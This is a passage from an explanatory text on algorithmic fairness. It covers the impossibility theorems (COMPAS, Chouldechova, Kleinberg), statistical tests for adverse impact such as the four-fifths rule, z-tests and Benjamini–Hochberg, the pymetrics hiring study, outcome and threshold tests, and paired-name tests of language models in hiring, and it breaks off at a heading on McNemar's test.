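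Northpointe replied that a high score was equally reliable for both groups, since about the same share of high-scoring Black and white defendants went on to have a new arrest. Other researchers confirmed that the scores were calibrated. The two sides had calculated their rates over different groups of people. ProPublica calculated the false positive rate, which is the share of defendants without a new arrest who had received a high score. Northpointe calculated the precision, which is the share of high-scoring defendants who went on to have a new arrest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that the principle of treating like cases alike cannot settle the dispute, because "like" could mean having the same outcome or having the same score.

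Chouldechova reanalysed the records of 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants and found that both sides' figures were correct. At cut-offs of 4 and above, precision was about equal for the two groups, but error rates differed. A large gap in error rates remained even at a cut-off of 7, which critics had suggested because they considered ProPublica's too low. Criminal history did not fully explain the gap. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, number of previous offences and seriousness of the charge.

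### Why equal precision and equal error rates conflict

Chouldechova also showed that the gap was not due to chance. Her proof requires only counting. In a group of N people with base rate p, let t be the true positive rate and q the precision.

- The group has Np qualified people, and the system selects Npt of them.
- Those people make up a share q of everyone selected, so the system selects Npt/q people in total.
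- The number of unqualified people it selects is therefore Npt/q − Npt, which equals Npt × (1 − q)/q.
- The group has N(1 − p) unqualified people altogether. Dividing by this number gives the false positive rate.

The result is

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − q)/q × t

In the running example, both groups have a precision of 0.8 and a true positive rate of 0.8. For group A, with a base rate of 0.5, the formula gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. For group B, with a base rate of 0.2, it gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. Only p/(1 − p), the odds that a member of the group is qualified, differs between the two calculations. These odds are four times as high in A as in B, so the false positive rate must also be four times as high.

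The employer can close this gap only by opening another. The table gives three ways to do it.

| What the employer does | Precision (A, B) | True positive rate (A, B) | False positive rate (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original decisions | 80%, 80% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 5% |
| Selects 120 more unqualified people from B | 80%, 50% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% |
| Selects only 125 people from A, 100 of them qualified | 80%, 80% | 20%, 80% | 5%, 5% |
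| Avoids 75 of its 100 mistaken selections from A | 94%, 80% | 80%, 80% | 5%, 5% |

Selecting more unqualified people from B does not help the qualified people there. Selecting fewer people from A means rejecting 300 qualified people whom the system used to accept. Avoiding mistaken selections from A is clearly the best of the three options, but it requires better information about A's applicants, which may not exist, and precision would still be unequal.

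In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest, which corresponds to odds of 1.04 and 0.64. If precision and true positive rates were equal across the two groups, the false positive rate would have to be 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was nearly two, largely because COMPAS also flagged a higher share of the Black defendants who had a new arrest. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the Black false positive rate to match the white rate, without changing precision, would mean failing to flag about 70% of the Black defendants who had a new arrest.

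The choice of measure affects punishment. Suppose a court adds 12 months to the sentence of anyone with a high score, and the false positive rates of two groups differ by 20 percentage points. Among people who would not have offended again, those in the group with the higher rate will serve 2.4 months longer on average. Chouldechova proved this relation for a simple sentencing rule of this kind.

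### The theorem about scores

A yes-or-no decision discards much of the information in a score, so a more detailed score might seem to offer a way out. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that it does not. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
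- People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if every person's outcome can be predicted perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates.

The running example illustrates the main steps of the proof. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of qualified people in it, which is 500 for A and 200 for B. Let x be the average score of unqualified people and y the average score of qualified people. The other two conditions make x and y the same in both groups. For A, 500x + 500y = 500, so x + y = 1. For B, 800x + 200y = 200, so 4x + y = 1. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 3x = 0, so x = 0 and y = 1. Every unqualified person must therefore score 0% and every qualified person 100%.

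If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and would have many other solutions. The simplest is to give everybody the base rate as their score, which meets all three conditions but does not help in choosing between applicants. Equal base rates therefore make it possible to meet the conditions, but a given score may still fail to meet them.

The theorem applies to any scores, whether they come from software or from a judge's or recruiter's estimates, so replacing the software with people would not avoid the conflict.

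Requiring equal selection rates creates a similar conflict. A calibrated score must average 50% in group A and 20% in group B, so it cannot have the same distribution in both. Smola and Smola (2026) prove a broader version in *The Pokémon Theorem*, which covers a score's whole distribution. If base rates differ, a useful but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of three conditions: the same distribution in both groups, the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome, and the same meaning for a given score in both groups. They also note that researchers on educational and employment tests proved conflicts of this kind in the 1960s and 1970s, long before COMPAS.

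The result that gives their paper its name is that no finite list of measures can certify that a system is fair, even when base rates are equal. Most fairness measures compare the average of some quantity in two groups. Two groups might have the same average income but a different spread, or the same average and spread but a different share of very poor people. If the groups' data differ at all, some quantity not on the list will reveal a difference that the listed measures miss. This is a good reason to distrust a system that merely passes a checklist. But under the theorem, any difference between the groups' data counts as a violation, and many such differences would not seem unfair to anyone.

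### Approximate fairness

Few employers or courts would insist on exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) examined what is possible when small differences between groups are allowed, suggesting that 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be satisfactory in some settings. From the formulas and from tests on five real datasets, they concluded that, with such differences allowed, many models can have similar precision, false positive rates and false negative rates in both groups, even when base rates differ moderately. This is consistent with the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that approximate fairness also becomes impossible as the permitted differences shrink towards zero, unless the data come close to one of the two exceptions.

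Bell and colleagues also found that having fewer places to fill can make more models acceptable. The running example suggests why. Suppose the employer can take only 125 people from A and 50 from B, and 80% of those taken from each group are qualified. The true positive rate is then 20% in both groups, while the false positive rates are 5% and 1.25%. The gap between the false positive rates has shrunk from 15 points to 3.75, which would pass a five-point tolerance. An unqualified person from A is still four times as likely to get a place as one from B. Whether this counts as approximately fair depends on whether one uses the difference between the rates or their ratio. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) uses the ratio instead of the more common difference.

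Smola and Smola calculate the minimum unfairness of a yes-or-no decision system from how informative it is and how much the groups' base rates differ. They measure informativeness as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. They measure unfairness as the gap in selection rates between the groups plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. The minimum unfairness is the gap in base rates multiplied by the informativeness. Suppose the system has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, so its informativeness is 0.6. The base rates differ by 0.3, so the minimum is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The system selects 50% of A and 32% of B, and since this 18-point gap is its only unfairness, it is exactly at the minimum. The employer could halve the gap by giving the same answer to a randomly chosen half of the applicants, but this would also halve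 the informativeness.

The researchers compared this limit with existing methods for removing information about group membership from data. On two income datasets and the COMPAS data, most of these methods fell well short of the limit, so they lost more predictive power than was mathematically necessary. A poor method can therefore make the conflict between measures look worse than it is.

In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) calculate the total amount of unfairness that developers have to distribute. They assume the score is calibrated for the whole population, but not necessarily for each group. The total, a weighted sum of the gaps between the groups, then equals the model's average squared error multiplied by a measure of how much outcomes differ between the groups. In the running example, this measure is A's share of all qualified people (500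 of 700, or 71%) minus its share of all unqualified people (500 of 1,300, or 38%).

For the employer's decisions, the formula gives an average squared error of 0.118 and a total of 0.039. These figures have no everyday meaning, but the total can be split by source. About 41% of it comes from the gap in false positive rates. The other 59% comes from the gap in the share of rejected people who were qualified, which none of the five rates in the running example measures. That share was 20% in A but only 5% in B, so a rejection is less reliable for an applicant from A.

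Under this identity, halving the squared error also halves the total. Elzayn and Goldin therefore regard accuracy and fairness as complements, although improving one measure of fairness may still reduce accuracy. When they tried common fairness tools on COMPAS and other standard datasets, the tools mostly moved unfairness from one measure to another, and those that reduced accuracy tended to increase the total. However, gaps in opposite directions cancel out, so the total can be small even when individual gaps are large.

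The conflict can also disappear when the outcome is a quantity, such as an exam mark, instead of a yes or no. Elzayn and Goldin construct a case in which marks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and everyone in the upper half gets a score of 0.75 and everyone in the lower half 0.25. One group makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half. The score is imperfect and the groups' average marks differ, but the score is calibrated in both groups and is the same for people with equal marks. The case depends on the groups being alike within each half, which real groups seldom are. Still, the theorem for yes-or-no outcomes does not automatically apply to other kinds of outcome.

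*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) combines two other ways to relax the problem. One is to require calibration of the scores but equal error rates only of the decisions that follow. Chouldechova's identity implies that the precision of those decisions will still differ between the groups if base rates do. The other is to account for how people change their behaviour in response to the rule. Jung and colleagues had earlier found that the rule that minimises crime has equal error rates, provided the evidence about people is distributed identically in both groups.

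### Whether fairness requires these measures

If two measures conflict, perhaps fairness does not require both. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, examined eleven proposed measures and argued that only one, calibration within groups, could be required for fairness.

In Hedden's argument, each person receives a coin labeled with its exact chance of landing heads, and then goes at random into one of two rooms. The task is to predict whose coins will land heads. The best possible method is to use the number on the label as the score and predict heads if it is above 50%. This method ignores the rooms, so it is hard to see how it could treat anyone unfairly because of their room.

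Suppose Room A has 12 coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 with a 12.5% chance, while Room B has 10 coins with a 60% chance and 10 with a 40% chance. If the coins land heads at exactly their stated rates, each room gets 10 heads from 20 coins. The base rates are then equal, but the other measures differ.

| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 60% | 50% |
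| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 69% | 52% |

Calibration is the only criterion this example does not rule out. Room B has worse error rates because its coins all have close to a 50% chance of heads, which makes them harder to predict. Hedden concludes that a gap in error rates may be evidence of unfairness but is not unfair in itself. If using a fair prediction leads to injustice, the remedy may be to change the decision or the conditions in society rather than the prediction.

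Critics object that race is not like being in a room, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several versions of this objection. Lazar and Stone argue that a model is unfair if it works less well for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve its predictions for that group without unreasonably harming predictions for others. Grant points out that disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so a reliable borrower from a poor neighbourhood may have no way of proving their reliability. Hu criticises calibration, arguing that a score calibrated for men and women, or for Black and white people, cannot be calibrated for every group a person belongs to unless it predicts perfectly. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, observes that in ordinary hiring, people do not regard a lack of calibration as proof of unfair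 bias.

Hedden's example proves that unequal error rates can occur without unfairness, but its relevance to lending depends on why one group is harder to predict. The label on each coin contains everything anyone could know about how it will land. Borrowers with thin credit files may look like the people in Room B, with scores bunched near the middle, but a lender could learn more about them by collecting other records. To use the example as a defence, a lender would have to show that its borrowers' files, like the coin labels, contain everything worth finding out.

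### Where unequal base rates come from

The theorems take the base rates as given, but the measured difference between groups may come from faulty labels. The COMPAS data record arrests rather than offences, and many offences never lead to an arrest. According to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, US police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Uneven policing could therefore exaggerate or conceal the true difference in base rates.

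In an earlier variation on the running example, managers had underrated 100 capable people in group B. The true base rate in B would then be 30% instead of 20%. At equal precision and equal true positive rates, A's false positive rate would have to be 2.3 times B's instead of four times. If managers had underrated 300 people, the true base rates would be equal and the theorem would no longer rule out satisfying every measure. Correcting the labels can therefore reduce or remove the conflict, but someone has to establish that the labels are wrong. Unequal base rates alone are not evidence of this, since unequal schooling, income or policing can also cause them.

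Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, objects to looking at each decision in isolation. An institution can also change what it uses the prediction for. A mistaken high score harms someone if it keeps them in prison, but not if it only gives them access to useful services. The institution may have more control over how it uses the score than over the base rates.

### Removable and unremovable biases

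Even random decisions would not be free of every bias, although Christopher Clifton, vice chair of the working group on algorithmic bias at the engineering association IEEE, says in its *The Bias Against Bias* that "getting rid of all bias completely means making random decisions". Suppose the employer holds a lottery that picks 350 people from each group. The lottery doesn't learn from past cases, so it needs no inductive bias. On average, it also selects 35% of the qualified and 35% of the unqualified people in both groups. But half of those it picks from A will be qualified, compared with only a fifth of those from B, so precision is unequal. The employer has also made a value choice by deciding that being qualified should not count.

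A decision system always needs some assumption to learn and some judgement about errors, and when base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect, some gap between the groups will remain. An institution can change any particular assumption, judgement or gap. It can also make the remaining gap smaller by predicting more accurately, or less harmful by changing what the score is used for.

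Many of the biases that have caused harm did not result from these limits. The St George's program did not have to mark down women, and the American health software did not have to predict spending instead of illness. Changing what the health software predicted removed most of its disparity. Adding missing faces to a training set or gathering better records for people with thin credit files can also reduce errors for one group without increasing them for another.

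The arithmetic can help distinguish avoidable gaps from unavoidable ones. If an employer's precision and true positive rates are equal across groups, differing base rates fully explain false positive rates of 20% and 5%. They would not explain why it selected 80% of the qualified people in group A but only 55% of those in group B, because the original figures show that precision and true positive rates can both be equal across groups with these base rates. That employer would have to look for another cause, such as sparse records for group B, a faulty label or a badly placed threshold.

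## Detecting bias by comparing outcomes between groups

An employer can look for the cause of a gap between groups only after finding the gap. The usual way to find one is to count how many people from each group the system selected and compare the rates. This requires records of the decisions and of each person's group, but no access to the model itself. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a decision, such as who gets an interview for a particular job, and the groups to compare.
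2. Find out which group each applicant belongs to.
3. Calculate each group's selection rate, then its impact ratio, which is that rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group.
4. Test whether chance could explain the gap.
5. If reliable outcomes exist, compare error rates and check calibration.

### Choosing the decision and the groups

Hiring usually involves several decisions, and the result of a bias check depends on which one the auditor examines. Suppose 1,000 people from each of groups A and B apply for a job. A screening model passes 600 from A and 400 from B, and interviewers then hire 200 from each. The whole process selects 20% of each group, although the model passed B's applicants at two-thirds of A's rate.

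The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law, adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures with three other agencies in 1978 (EEOC, 2024). Under these guidelines, agencies first check the total selection process for a job for adverse impact. If they find none in this "bottom line", they usually don't examine the separate stages. An auditor of a decision system should also examine the model's stage, because interviewers cannot hire people the model has already rejected.

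The guidelines call for employers to keep records by sex and by race or ethnic group. An auditor can also compare groups defined by sex and race together, since a system may treat Black women differently from Black men and from white women. However, each further division leaves fewer people in each group. Employers can ask applicants for this information, but many do not answer. Some auditors instead infer race from names and addresses, which introduces errors.

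### The four-fifths rule

Under the four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. In the running example, the system selects 50% of A and 20% of B, so B's impact ratio is 0.4.

Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap might not count if the numbers are small and the gap is not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting drive has brought in applicants unlike the usual ones.

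The exceptions are useful because a ratio can make a gap look larger or smaller than it is. If an employer selects 2% of applicants from group A and 1% from group B, the impact ratio is 0.5, but the gap is only ten applicants per thousand. If it selects 99% from group A and 96% from group B, the ratio is 0.97, but it rejects group B's applicants four times as often as group A's.

The rule's legal standing is now in doubt. The EEOC's technical document *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how adverse impact applies to AI tools. But the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines are unconstitutional. It argued that they make employers liable for unequal effects regardless of intent, and so push employers to take race into account. The opinion lacks the force of law, and employers can still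 be liable, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The EEOC has since moved to withdraw the guidelines and sent its proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

### Testing whether chance explains a gap

A large gap in a small sample may be luck. The two-proportion z-test compares the gap with what chance would normally produce. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate of the two groups combined. Then

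z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

The top of the fraction is the observed gap, and the bottom is the typical size of a gap that would arise by chance if both groups had the same underlying rate. By convention, a gap is statistically significant when z is at least 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, only about 5% of the time.

Suppose an employer selects 60% of group A and 40% of group B, with 1,000 applicants in each group. The combined rate is 50%, so the denominator of z is √(0.25 × 0.002), or about 0.022, and z is 0.2/0.022, or about 8.9, which is too large for chance to be a plausible explanation. With 30 applicants in each group, the employer would select 18 people from A and 12 from B at the same rates. The denominator rises to 0.129 and z falls to about 1.5, which is not significant. The impact ratio is 0.67 in both cases. A gap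 of this size becomes significant only with about 50 or more applicants per group, so a small employer can treat groups very differently without a significance test detecting it.

If an auditor tests 100 positions where the groups' true selection rates are equal, about five will show a significant gap by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits these false alarms. It uses each position's p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the true rates were equal. A z of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05.

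The auditor ranks the positions from the smallest p-value to the largest. If there are m positions, the limit for the one ranked k is 0.05 × k/m. The auditor finds the last position in the ranking whose p-value is within its limit, and counts that position and all those ranked before it as significant. For five positions, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. If the p-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30, the first three positions are significant. The fourth would be significant if tested alone, but its p-value exceeds its limit of 0.04. On average, the correction keeps false alarms to at most 5% of the positions it flags.

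### Gaps that disappear in the total

When numbers are too small, the guidelines let agencies consider results from a longer period or from similar uses of the same procedure elsewhere. Pooling results from different jobs is riskier, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose all 1,000 people in each group apply for both a warehouse job and a finance job.

| Job | Selected from A | Selected from B | Lower impact ratio |
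|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Warehouse | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 0.67 (group A) |
| Finance | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 0.67 (group B) |
| Both together | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 1.00 |

Groups A and B have equal results overall, but each job fails the four-fifths rule, with a z of about 8.9. The system is steering A towards finance and B towards the warehouse.

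Pooling can also create a gap that exists in neither job. Suppose the warehouse selects 60% of applicants from each group and the finance firm selects 20%. If 800 people from A apply to the warehouse and 200 to the finance firm, while 200 people from B apply to the warehouse and 800 to the finance firm, the two employers together select 520 people from A and 280 from B. The impact ratio is then 0.54, although neither employer prefers A. An auditor should therefore compare people who applied for the same job before pooling the results.

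### The pymetrics study

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of masking in real decisions. The researchers studied pymetrics, a company whose software screens applicants for many employers. The data cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information, but it could not veto their findings.

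Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that are meant to measure traits such as processing speed, planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees in the role play from how random people in its database play. The model therefore predicts how closely an applicant resembles the employer's chosen staff, which may differ from how well the applicant would do the job. It recommends applicants who score above 0.5. On average, the models recommended 58.2% of a position's applicants. The rest had little chance of having a person read their application, since the average position attracted 2,404 applications.

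The researchers compared selection rates among applicants who had stated their race. In the pooled data, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. Every group passed the four-fifths rule. The researchers then tested each position separately, leaving out positions with fewer than 30 such applicants. They counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

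| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The results corrected with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure are the safer guide to how common adverse impact was across the vendor's positions. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the uncorrected results may be equally relevant to enforcement, because the EEOC can choose to investigate individual employers.

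The 82 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants received 25.87% of all applications from Black people. A larger share of Black applicants, 30.70%, applied to at least one of these positions, because people who applied for several jobs had more chances to encounter one. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (Stanford HAI, 2026), the researchers' summary for the public, mistakenly gives the first figure, rounded to 26%, as the share of Black applicants. For Asian people, the figures were 14.74% of applications and 18.53% of applicants. If the models had recommended both groups at the rate of the most-selected group at these positions, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have passed.

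Grouping the positions by occupation hid most of the adverse impact. Only architecture and engineering had average impact ratios below 0.8, for Black and Asian applicants, and those averages were based on at most ten positions. Sex alone made little difference, with adverse impact on women at 17 positions and on men at one. But when the researchers combined race and sex, 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact on their group. Part of this increase may come from the method, because the rule compares each group with the most-selected one, and the highest rate tends to rise with the number of groups.

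Earlier examinations of pymetrics had been more favourable. The company's researchers published selection rates in 2023 and found no gaps large enough to prompt scrutiny, but reported only totals across all applications. In 2021, outside researchers funded by pymetrics inspected seven of its models and confirmed that the company constrained the models during training to avoid adverse impact. Lewis Baker and Frida Polli co-wrote both papers.

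These findings are consistent with the later ones. Before an employer uses a model, pymetrics tries to remove bias from it, but the people who then apply may differ from those the company used for testing. A model that passes the company's test can therefore fail when it is tested on actual applicants. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics developed its models, so they could not tell whether this happened, but their results show that a check during training was not enough. They recommend that auditors measure adverse impact for each position, and warn that official guidance on New York City's audit law appears to allow a vendor to merge data from several employers.

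Race is missing for about 60% of applicants, so the researchers could not test many positions and missed some of the people affected. They expect that they undercounted adverse impact as a result, but the percentages could be wrong in either direction if applicants who state their race differ from those who do not. US law may not cover many of the decisions, because only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country and more than half gave none. The study also covers one vendor's game-based tests from before 2023, and résumé screening or newer tools built on language models may behave differently.

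Bommasani and colleagues did not measure whether the scores predicted job success, observe whom the employers hired, or compare pymetrics with hiring done without it. Their public summary says that such tools "increase racial bias", which goes further than the study's evidence.

### Rejection by every employer

The study also found a harm that comparisons between groups can miss, which Bommasani and colleagues call systemic rejection. It occurs when someone applies for several positions and the software recommends them for none. This happened to 10% of people who submitted four applications and 4% of those who submitted ten. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, the figures would have been about 3% and almost zero. Whatever the number of applications, systemic rejection was also more common than in the researchers' own baseline, which used each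 position's actual rejection rate. The 4% figure is less certain than the 10% because it represents only about 20 of the 522 people who submitted exactly ten applications.

The software makes repeated rejection more likely because pymetrics stores a person's game results and reuses them for 330 days, so one bad session can affect every application in that time. The company also used 42 of its models at more than one employer, which guarantees an applicant the same score at each, though very few people applied to two employers that shared a model.

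For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the rate at which applicants were rejected everywhere they applied was close to what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues take this as evidence that having a single vendor causes the excess of such rejections. But Kline and colleagues made their fictitious applicants about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability, and even employers that decide independently will tend to reject the same weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality and that this affects the finding, so the size of the vendor's contribution remains unknown.

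A simulation gives a better idea of an applicant's options. The researchers had pymetrics score 939 people with 495 of its models. Every person received at least 52 recommendations, so no one was rejected by every model. But people do not apply for every job. When the researchers limited each person to models that had also assessed similar applicants, a person needed 25 applications for the chance of being rejected by all of them to fall below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, 10 applications would have been enough.

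### Why a gap does not prove unfair treatment

A low impact ratio is a reason to investigate, but US courts do not treat it as proof of unlawful discrimination. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, the person suing must first show that a particular practice causes the disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

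Two Supreme Court cases show why the reason for a gap matters. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the employer required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Court ruled that Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, prohibited them even if the employer had not intended to discriminate. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The Court ruled that discarding them was itself discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable for using the results.

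The running example also has a large gap that may have an innocent explanation. Group B's impact ratio is 0.4, and z is about 14, but precision and the true positive rate are the same in both groups. The gap comes from the difference in base rates if the labels are right, but it is partly the result of prejudice if managers underrated people in B. An auditor needs other evidence to tell which explanation is correct, because the selection rates would be the same under either one.

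Equal selection rates can also hide poor treatment. Suppose the employer selects 200 people from each group, choosing carefully in A and at random in B. Of those selected, 160 from A are qualified, compared with only 40 from B. The impact ratio is 1.0, but a qualified person has a 32% chance of selection in A and only a 20% chance in B.

This is why the procedure's last step compares error rates and calibration. To check calibration, an auditor sorts people into bands by score, such as 60–70%, and calculates the share of each group in each band who had the predicted outcome. Within each band, the two groups' shares should be close. If base rates differ, some of the other measures will conflict, so the auditor should decide beforehand which ones matter most for the decision.

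### Comparing similar applicants

Researchers can also look for an innocent explanation by comparing people who are alike in relevant respects. In this benchmark test, they might compare lending rates for Black and white applicants with the same credit score, income and savings, as in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024). But the decision-maker may have known something relevant that is missing from the records. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) gives the example of police officers who search drivers for behaving evasively. If evasiveness reliably indicates contraband and is more common in one group, but is not recorded, the test may wrongly indicate discrimination.

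When a model makes the decision, an auditor may have every input it used, but adjusting for all of them makes any gap between groups disappear, because two people with identical inputs get identical scores. For example, if the model marks people down for a postcode that acts as a proxy for race, comparing only people with the same postcode will hide the bias the auditor is looking for. The auditor should adjust only for differences that justify different treatment, and choosing them requires a judgement about the job or the loan.

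### How outcome tests can mislead

An employer sees only how the people it hired perform, so it can calculate precision but not the true or false positive rate. The economist Gary Becker proposed a test of discrimination, called the outcome test, that needs only this information. A researcher compares how often decisions about each group turn out well. For example, if minority borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the lender may have accepted only exceptionally strong minority applicants.

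The test can give the wrong answer because it uses the average repayment rate. A lender's standard is the lowest chance of repayment it will accept, but the average also depends on how far borrowers' chances are above that standard. Researchers call this infra-marginality. In this invented example, the lender knows each applicant's exact chance of repaying.

| Chance of repaying | Applicants from A | Applicants from B |
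|---|---:|---:|
| 90% | 500 | 0 |
| 65% | 0 | 400 |
| 55% | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 400 | 500 |

Suppose the lender accepts everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It lends to 600 people from group A, 84% of whom repay, and 500 from group B, 63% of whom repay. Judged by the outcome test, the lender seems to have set a higher standard for group A, although it applied the same standard to everyone.

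Now suppose the lender discriminates against B by requiring its members to have at least a 60% chance of repaying, while still accepting members of A with a 50% chance. It rejects the 100 people from B with a 55% chance but lends to equally reliable people from A. B's repayment rate rises to 65% but remains far below A's 84%, so the test still suggests that the lender is discriminating against A. Comparing lending rates would at least raise a doubt, because the lender now accepts 60% of A and only 40% of B. When the two comparisons disagree, it isn't safe to rely on either one alone.

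What a success rate means also depends on whether the decision helps or harms the person. A high repayment rate may mean that a group has to meet a stricter standard to get a loan. In police searches, a low success rate for a group suggests that officers search its members on weaker evidence. *Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests* (2020) applies the same reasoning to medicine. If a much higher share of tests come back positive for Black patients, doctors may be testing them only when they are very likely to be infected. But infection rates were also much higher among Black people, so the share of positive tests could differ even if doctors used the same standard for everyone.

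Simoiu and colleagues developed the threshold test to separate the standard from the mix of people. In the policing version, the researcher assumes that an officer searches a driver whenever the chance of finding contraband is above some threshold, which may differ by group. A statistical model then estimates the thresholds and the spread of risk within each group by fitting the observed rates of searches and finds. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) applies the test to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and finds that infra-marginality can make the outcome test misleading in practice. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) points out that the threshold test takes considerable statistical knowledge to carry out, which has discouraged its use.

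An auditor who has a model's scores does not need to estimate the threshold, because the institution has set it. The auditor can compare the groups' outcomes among people just above the threshold, instead of among everyone the system selected. Obermeyer and colleagues made a similar comparison at the health software's threshold and found that Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same help.

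## Detecting bias by changing only a name or group signal

A correspondence test separates unequal treatment from differences between applicants. The tester submits applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership, usually a name, and compares the decisions.

### Tests on human employers

Researchers developed the method to study people. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, some under distinctively Black names and some under distinctively White ones. Employers called back about 6.5% of the Black-named applicants and 9.7% of the White-named ones, according to Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

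Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, describe the much larger experiment whose data Bommasani and colleagues reused. They chose up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company and sent four pairs of applications to each job. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days, and a Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. On average employers contacted men and women equally often, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

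### Testing a language model with paired profiles

A language model can judge thousands of applications cheaply, so the method is easy to adapt:

1. Write a profile for a real job advertisement, with an education, a work history and an age.
2. Make two copies and give them names that signal different groups.
3. Show the model each copy separately, with the same instructions, and record its decision.
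4. Repeat this with many jobs, profiles and names, so that no single one dominates the result.
5. Count the pairs in which the two decisions differ, and in which direction.

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models from eight developers this way. They used 6,006 entry-level US job advertisements from companies like those in Kline's experiment, and wrote four pairs of profiles for each, 24,024 in all. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero. For gender, they compared men and women of the same race in 48,048 pairs.

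### McNemar's test

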